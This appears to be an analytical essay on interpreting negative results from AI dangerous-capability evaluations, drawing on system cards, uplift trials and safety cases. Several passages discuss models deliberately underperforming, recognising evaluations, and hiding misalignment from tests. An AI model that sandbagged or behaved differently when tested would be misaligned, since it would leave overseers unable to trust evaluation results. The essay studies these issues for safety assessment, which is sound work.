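A tester has to use judgement to choose a prior probability for unlisted dangers, then include it in the calculation. Negative results in the listed categories can lower that probability if the listed and unlisted dangers share a cause, but they barely lower it for a model already known to have high general ability.

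### What an inference across categories needs

The union bound can combine all of this into one limit. Let π_i be the prior probability of listed danger i and s_i the sensitivity of its own test. Let u be the prior for unlisted dangers, π_none the prior for no danger at all, and F the chance that at least one test raises a false alarm on a harmless model. A model with danger i can have only negative results if its own test missed that danger, which has probability π_i(1 − s_i). Adding these up, and assuming that no test detects an unlisted danger, gives

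odds of any danger after all-negative results ≤ [Σ π_i(1 − s_i) + u] / [π_none(1 − F)]

If ten dangers each have a prior probability of 2%, u is 1%, and each test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and no false alarms, then π_none is at least 79%. After ten negative results, the probability of any danger is at most 3.7%. If one of the tests could not detect its danger at all, that limit would be 5.7%.

The tester must know the test's sensitivity for each category, because a test with a high average sensitivity can still detect nothing in one category. When a category's sensitivity is unknown, the only safe assumption is that it is zero, which leaves π_i in the sum as if nobody had run the test.

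Combining tests to get a lower limit requires accounting for how they fail together. Two tests that each miss a danger 10% of the time would both miss it 1% of the time if their misses were independent. But if the model hides its ability from both tests in 5% of cases, and their misses are otherwise independent, both miss the danger 5.3% of the time. Adding more tests with the same weakness cannot bring this below 5%.

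The limit is valid whether or not the dangers are related. But a tester who wants to claim a limit lower than the sum, or to count a negative cyber result as evidence against chemical danger, must explain what links the categories.

The list must cover the important dangers. In the example, unlisted dangers contribute a third of the numerator, even though their prior, u, is only 1%. If u were 10%, π_none could be as low as 70%, and the limit would rise to 14.6%.

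Finally, the tests have to resemble deployment. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper limit on how badly particular models can score on a measure of risk "in a particular deployment setting". The last step is to extrapolate from the test to that setting. New tools can make this extrapolation fail, so *Safety Cases* (2024) asks for a large margin of safety when a developer argues that a model is incapable of harm. If there is a 5% chance that changes after release will create a danger the tested system didn't have, the 3.7% limit rises to 8.7%.

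Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached a similar list without the probabilities. In *Declare and Justify* they name three assumptions behind evaluations of existing models and seven behind forecasts about future ones:

| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Closest assumption in Barnett and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|
| Known sensitivity in each category | A blind test counts as reassurance | Proxy tasks are valid; elicitation is adequate |
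| Modelled dependence between tests | Repeated negative results count for too much | None of its own, though they discuss models that underperform deliberately |
| Modelled dependence between dangers | A result in one category wrongly clears another | Precursors are necessary and appear early enough |
| Adequate coverage | Unlisted dangers drop out of the total | Evaluators have considered all threats |
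| A link to deployment | The result describes a different system | Proxy tasks are valid; for future models, evaluators track everything that raises capability |

They think regulators should require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that development should stop if the justification is inadequate.

Some of their assumptions are stricter than the calculation requires. They consider a proxy task valid only if a model that fails it can't possibly do the dangerous task. A proxy that 95% of dangerous models can do would fail that standard, but a negative result on it could still be strong evidence. The calculation would count the other 5% as missed dangers.

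Their later paper goes further, concluding that evaluations can't establish upper limits on what a model can do. Its main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software weaknesses. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them in several, so the original set-up had detected only a twentieth of what the model could do. This is a good reason to distrust an unmeasured sensitivity, but the comparison with Naptime measures the original set-up's sensitivity, and a tester could use it to correct the earlier result.

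The uncertainty matters less for misuse than for a model acting on its own. To limit misuse, evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. Evaluators lose those advantages if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. For a model pursuing its own aims, evaluators would have to get close to the limit of its abilities, including any that humans lack and so can't demonstrate in training examples. Nobody knows how to measure a test's sensitivity to those abilities, so the only safe assumption is again that it is zero.

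## What do developers and regulators conclude from negative results?

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though no one has yet measured how sensitive most of its tests are. In May 2025, Anthropic released two models together. It concluded that one lacked a dangerous biological capability, but it could not rule out the same capability in the other. Whether such conclusions are reasonable depends on how likely the hazard still is after testing and how serious a mistake would be.

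### How low do the odds have to be?

Let q be the probability of the hazard after testing. If the developer acts as if the hazard is absent, the expected cost is q × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of missing a real hazard. If the developer acts as if it is present, the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_delay, where C_delay is the cost of a needless delay. The first cost is lower when

q/(1 − q) < C_delay/C_miss = 1/L

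where L is the same cost ratio as in Kaur's rule for releasing a model. A negative result brings the odds below 1/L only if the test's sensitivity is greater than

1 − (1 − f)/(L × prior odds)

With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the test needs these sensitivities:

| L | Prior of 2% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | no test needed | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.996 |

L differs between categories because the harms differ. Suppose L is 10 for a cyber capability that defenders could counter within days and 1,000 for a capability that could help start a pandemic. If the prior probability of each is 20%, a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 would be good enough for the cyber capability but far too weak for the pandemic one.

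Company policies reflect such differences without giving a value for L. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The company won't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development.

L also depends on which precaution the developer would take. Adding a filter usually costs less than holding back a model, so C_delay is smaller and L is larger. A developer who can add a filter should therefore do so at a lower probability of danger than would justify holding back the model.

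### One capability ruled out and one not

Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use CBRN weapons. The protections include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and better security against theft of its weights. Anthropic applied them to Claude Opus 4 but not to the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but that it "could not rule out the need".

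The models' system card, a long report on their testing, distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. A rule-in evaluation tries to show that a model has crossed a threshold. A rule-out evaluation tries to show that it hasn't, and if the model misses the target, Anthropic considers that it can "confidently determine" that the capability is absent. This assumes a sensitivity close to 1, although the company doesn't give a figure. The main biological results were:

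| Test | Result needed to rule out danger | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | At most 2.8 times the control score | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts | Below 50% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Below the expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
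| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on fewer than 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | No design that both works and evades screening | None | None |

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of seven developers to have reported a human trial. In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those who also had Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

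Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, so taken literally, it was negative. Anthropic rightly considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. Each average had a margin of 11 to 13 percentage points. If those margins are standard deviations among about nine participants, the 95% interval for the true ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, so only Sonnet 4's interval is entirely below 2.8. If the margins are standard errors, both intervals include 2.8, and the trial couldn't rule out the danger for either model.

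The trial also had an upper limit of 5 times the control score, above which Anthropic would have seen significant additional risk. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much. The alternative limit, a raw gain of 0.8, was also impossible to reach because the largest possible gain was 0.75. Staying below these limits was therefore no evidence of safety.

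The decision on Opus 4 fits the rule above. Anthropic could add safeguards instead of delaying the release, and it reserved the right to remove them if further study showed that the model didn't need them. The safeguards used some extra computing and blocked some legitimate requests. If the odds that the model had the capability were 1 to 9 after the tests, the safeguards were worth adding as long as a missed hazard would do more than nine times as much harm as a needless safeguard. OpenAI made a similar choice when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it was.

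The case for ruling out ASL-3 capabilities in Sonnet 4 is weaker than Anthropic suggests. The model exceeded the limit on three of the six tests in the table. Anthropic set the image questions aside because even its previous model had beaten the experts on them. That is fair, but it means the questions can't help clear a model either. On the two virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored in a middle zone where the company's own rules required more evaluation. It stayed within the limits on the other three tests, but Opus 4 got the same results on the knowledge questions and the DNA test, and they weren't enough to clear it. The human trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Deloitte's experts also questioned the model and found that it performed much like its predecessor. Sonnet 4 plausibly lacked the capability, but these tests don't justify near certainty.

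They also cover only biology, but the threshold covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. Anthropic ran no tests for those itself and relied on government partners. It didn't publish the nuclear and radiological results, and the US nuclear agency gave even Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. An outside reader therefore can't estimate how sensitive those tests were.

### When a sibling or successor sets off the alarm

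OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that its new models did not reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two of them, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. The conclusion follows only if a model at the Critical level would have completed an attack with the tools and time the testers allowed. The partial exploits suggest that the models were not far from a complete one, so a modest weakness in elicitation could have changed the result.

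Eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did reach the Critical level. OpenAI had first announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) then confirmed them. If OpenAI used similar tests for both releases, Astra was in effect a positive control, showing that the July tests could detect Critical capabilities in at least some models. But Astra may have been well above the threshold, and its result would then be weak evidence that the tests would have detected a model just above it.

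A closer control appeared in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's judgment that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, had not. If both models took the same tests, Astra's positive result makes Sol's negative result more credible. Developers could strengthen many negative results by publishing a more capable model's results on the same tasks.

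The same release included a negative result from a much narrower biological test. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked two experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new biological threats out of a version of Astra without guardrails, using minimal, open-ended prompts as someone without specialised knowledge might. The experts concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests" and struggles to combine known concepts into novel threats. This is reasonable evidence about an unskilled user with simple prompts, but much weaker evidence about a biologist who guides the model step by step, because the experts were told not to work that way.

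In another test in the release, an outside company measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow Astra could carry out alone. The test could not produce a negative result because OpenAI had not yet decided what score would be concerning.

### Judging a new model by the last one

Anthropic's more recent verdicts on biology concern a higher threshold, CB-2, for help with developing novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, judged "with some uncertainty" that the model couldn't replace the rare experts such work requires. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same verdict because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold.

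The verdict on Opus 5.5 is only as reliable as the verdict on Mythos 5.1. If there was a 10% chance that Mythos 5.1 had the capability and the tests missed it, and the two models really are alike, then Opus 5.5 also has about a 10% chance of having it, however closely their scores match. Anthropic kept the same expanded biological safeguards in place for Opus 5.5 as for its earlier general-release models, so its decision didn't rest on the verdict alone.

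For AI research, the company had more direct evidence about the hazard, because it measured the pace of its own development work instead of using a proxy task. It looked for a sustained doubling of that pace due to AI and found none. The sensitivity of this measurement depends on how well a company can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes its pace, and on how long a speed-up takes to become visible.

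### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind claims that the system is unable to cause the harm:

- To cause the harm, the model would have to be able to do a certain task.
- If the model could do the task, the tests would have shown it.
- The tests did not show it.
- Therefore the model can't cause the harm.

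The second line is Walton's conditional premise again, and it depends on the test's sensitivity, s. If s is 0.9, the line is false for one capable model in ten. The conclusion should then be a probability, the q in the decision rule, and the safety case has to show that q is low enough for that category's L.

An inability argument is attractive because, if it is right, the model needs no safeguards. But if a developer relies on it alone and it is wrong, nothing else protects people. The developer can instead combine it with an argument about safeguards. If q is the probability that the model is capable despite the negative result, and b is the probability that the safeguards would fail against a capable model, the probability of both is q × b. With q at 2.6% and b at 10%, that is 0.26%.

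Anthropic combined arguments in this way in its Risk Report of August 2026. Its case about misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) starts with an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that the company would probably contain it. But the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. That would undermine both the capability and alignment tests at once, so the probabilities for the separate claims can't simply be multiplied.

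### How much weight do imperfect results deserve?

Developers can make up for an imperfect test by setting its limit below the level that worries them. In Anthropic's human trial, a model with a true ratio exactly at the limit of 2.8 would have scored below it about half the time. On the more favourable reading of the margins, a model with a true ratio of 3.5 would have exceeded the limit nearly nine times in ten. If real danger starts at 3.5, the trial was fairly likely to detect it, despite having few participants.

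Many tests are also easier than causing the real harm. The participants only had to write a plan, not obtain materials, work in a laboratory or persist for months, and every one of them still made at least one critical mistake. As with written benchmarks, leaving out those steps should cause false alarms more often than misses.

OpenAI argued in the GPT-5.6 card that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that it had placed safeguards along the whole chain. On this view, demanding near-perfect tests ignores the other barriers to harm, which provide most of the protection. If a missed capability leads to harm only one time in a hundred, the expected harm from a miss falls by a factor of 100. An L of 1,000 then becomes 10, and with a 20% prior the required sensitivity falls from 0.996 to 0.62.

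The case against relying on negative results starts with the fact that few tests have a measured sensitivity. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues, much as Barnett and Thiergart do, that evaluations can give only a lower limit on risk. That is a fair description of tests whose sensitivity nobody has measured.

One missed capability could weaken several barriers at once, because a model that writes better plans may also be better at diagnosing failed experiments or getting DNA orders past screening. In that case, a developer can't assume that the harm would follow only one time in a hundred.

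Comparisons with earlier models can hide a slow rise in danger. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4 scored 0.45, only slightly above the previous model's 0.41, but both scores were well above the 0.10 or so that the test's makers expected from human experts. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes mask the crossing of a threshold, and declined to treat the result as strong evidence.

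Lower scores can be ambiguous too. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of biological tests but showed more signs of recognising evaluations, so the scores alone can't show whether the model was less capable or the tests were less sensitive. Mowshowitz worried that the model might have underperformed deliberately, though mainly out of a general concern about such behaviour.

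Finally, developers choose the tests, set the limits and interpret the scores that fall in between, and they profit from releasing the model. I think this conflict of interest is a decisive reason not to rely on an inability argument alone in a category with a large L, because any generous assumption about the test's sensitivity directly affects the conclusion. Where strong safeguards stay on regardless of the result, a mistaken verdict does less damage, and an imperfect negative result can reasonably help to decide how strict the safeguards should be.

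### What would a reader need to know?

Kaur's reporting template has 22 entries, which evaluators should complete for each model and each category of harm before they use a negative result in a safety case. The entries include the two rates needed for the likelihood ratio, the exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs, the number of responses per prompt, and how strongly those responses depend on one another. Evaluators must also state L and the prior odds, as well as the strongest claim the results support.

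Under one entry, evaluators consider whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible number of clean trials to be convincing (Kaur's second theorem). If so, they should say that negative results can't settle the matter and name the other evidence they rely on. Kaur also wants developers to register their tests and decision criteria in advance, and independent bodies to judge whether a test's design can support the claim.

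Current disclosures fall well short of this. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials. None of the nine described how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur writes that laboratories often build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish how often their tests detect those models.

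Bowen and colleagues found more basic gaps in disclosures from 2024. Meta's public account of its CBRN tests of Llama 3.1 was a single sentence, which reported no "meaningful uplift" for malicious actors and didn't specify whether the tested version had safeguards. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on, although customers could remove them by fine-tuning the model. Readers of either report can't tell whether the model was unable to help or refused to.

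The European Union's AI Act leaves most such details to a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code's second draft, as Bowen and colleagues quote it, developers were to compare a model's risk "with and without safety and security mitigations" and to evaluate separately what the model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it refuses dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues cautioned that later drafts might not keep these requirements, which would make it harder to present a refusal as an inability. A regulator would still need the test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate to work out how much a negative result should count.

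SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, was less specific. It would have required developers to make a reasonable safety case, but it did not explicitly require tests both with and without safeguards.

### When does a negative result expire?

A negative result applies to a particular model with particular tools, tested against a particular threshold. It needs review when any of these changes. Further training can add a capability, and so can new software around an unchanged model. In September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card covering "dots", which are always-on agents built on Astra. A test that gave Astra a few hours on a task would be weak evidence about an agent that runs continuously.

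New evidence about the tests can also weaken an old result. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Revising a threshold can have the same effect, and in the same report Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

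Regular reviews can catch some of these changes. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026. The policy focuses less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk, and it includes regular reports covering all the company's models. When a model is a large step up in capability, the company must also explain what that means for its last report.

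The decision rule can be used to set an expiry date. Suppose that a negative result leaves a 2.6% probability of a dangerous capability, and that each monthly update has a 1% chance of introducing it. As with Sweden's foxes, the probability of danger after m updates is

1 − 0.974 × 0.99^m

If L is 10, the odds stay below 1/10 for six updates and exceed it at the seventh. If L is 30, the first update pushes them above 1/30, and the developer has to test again within a month.
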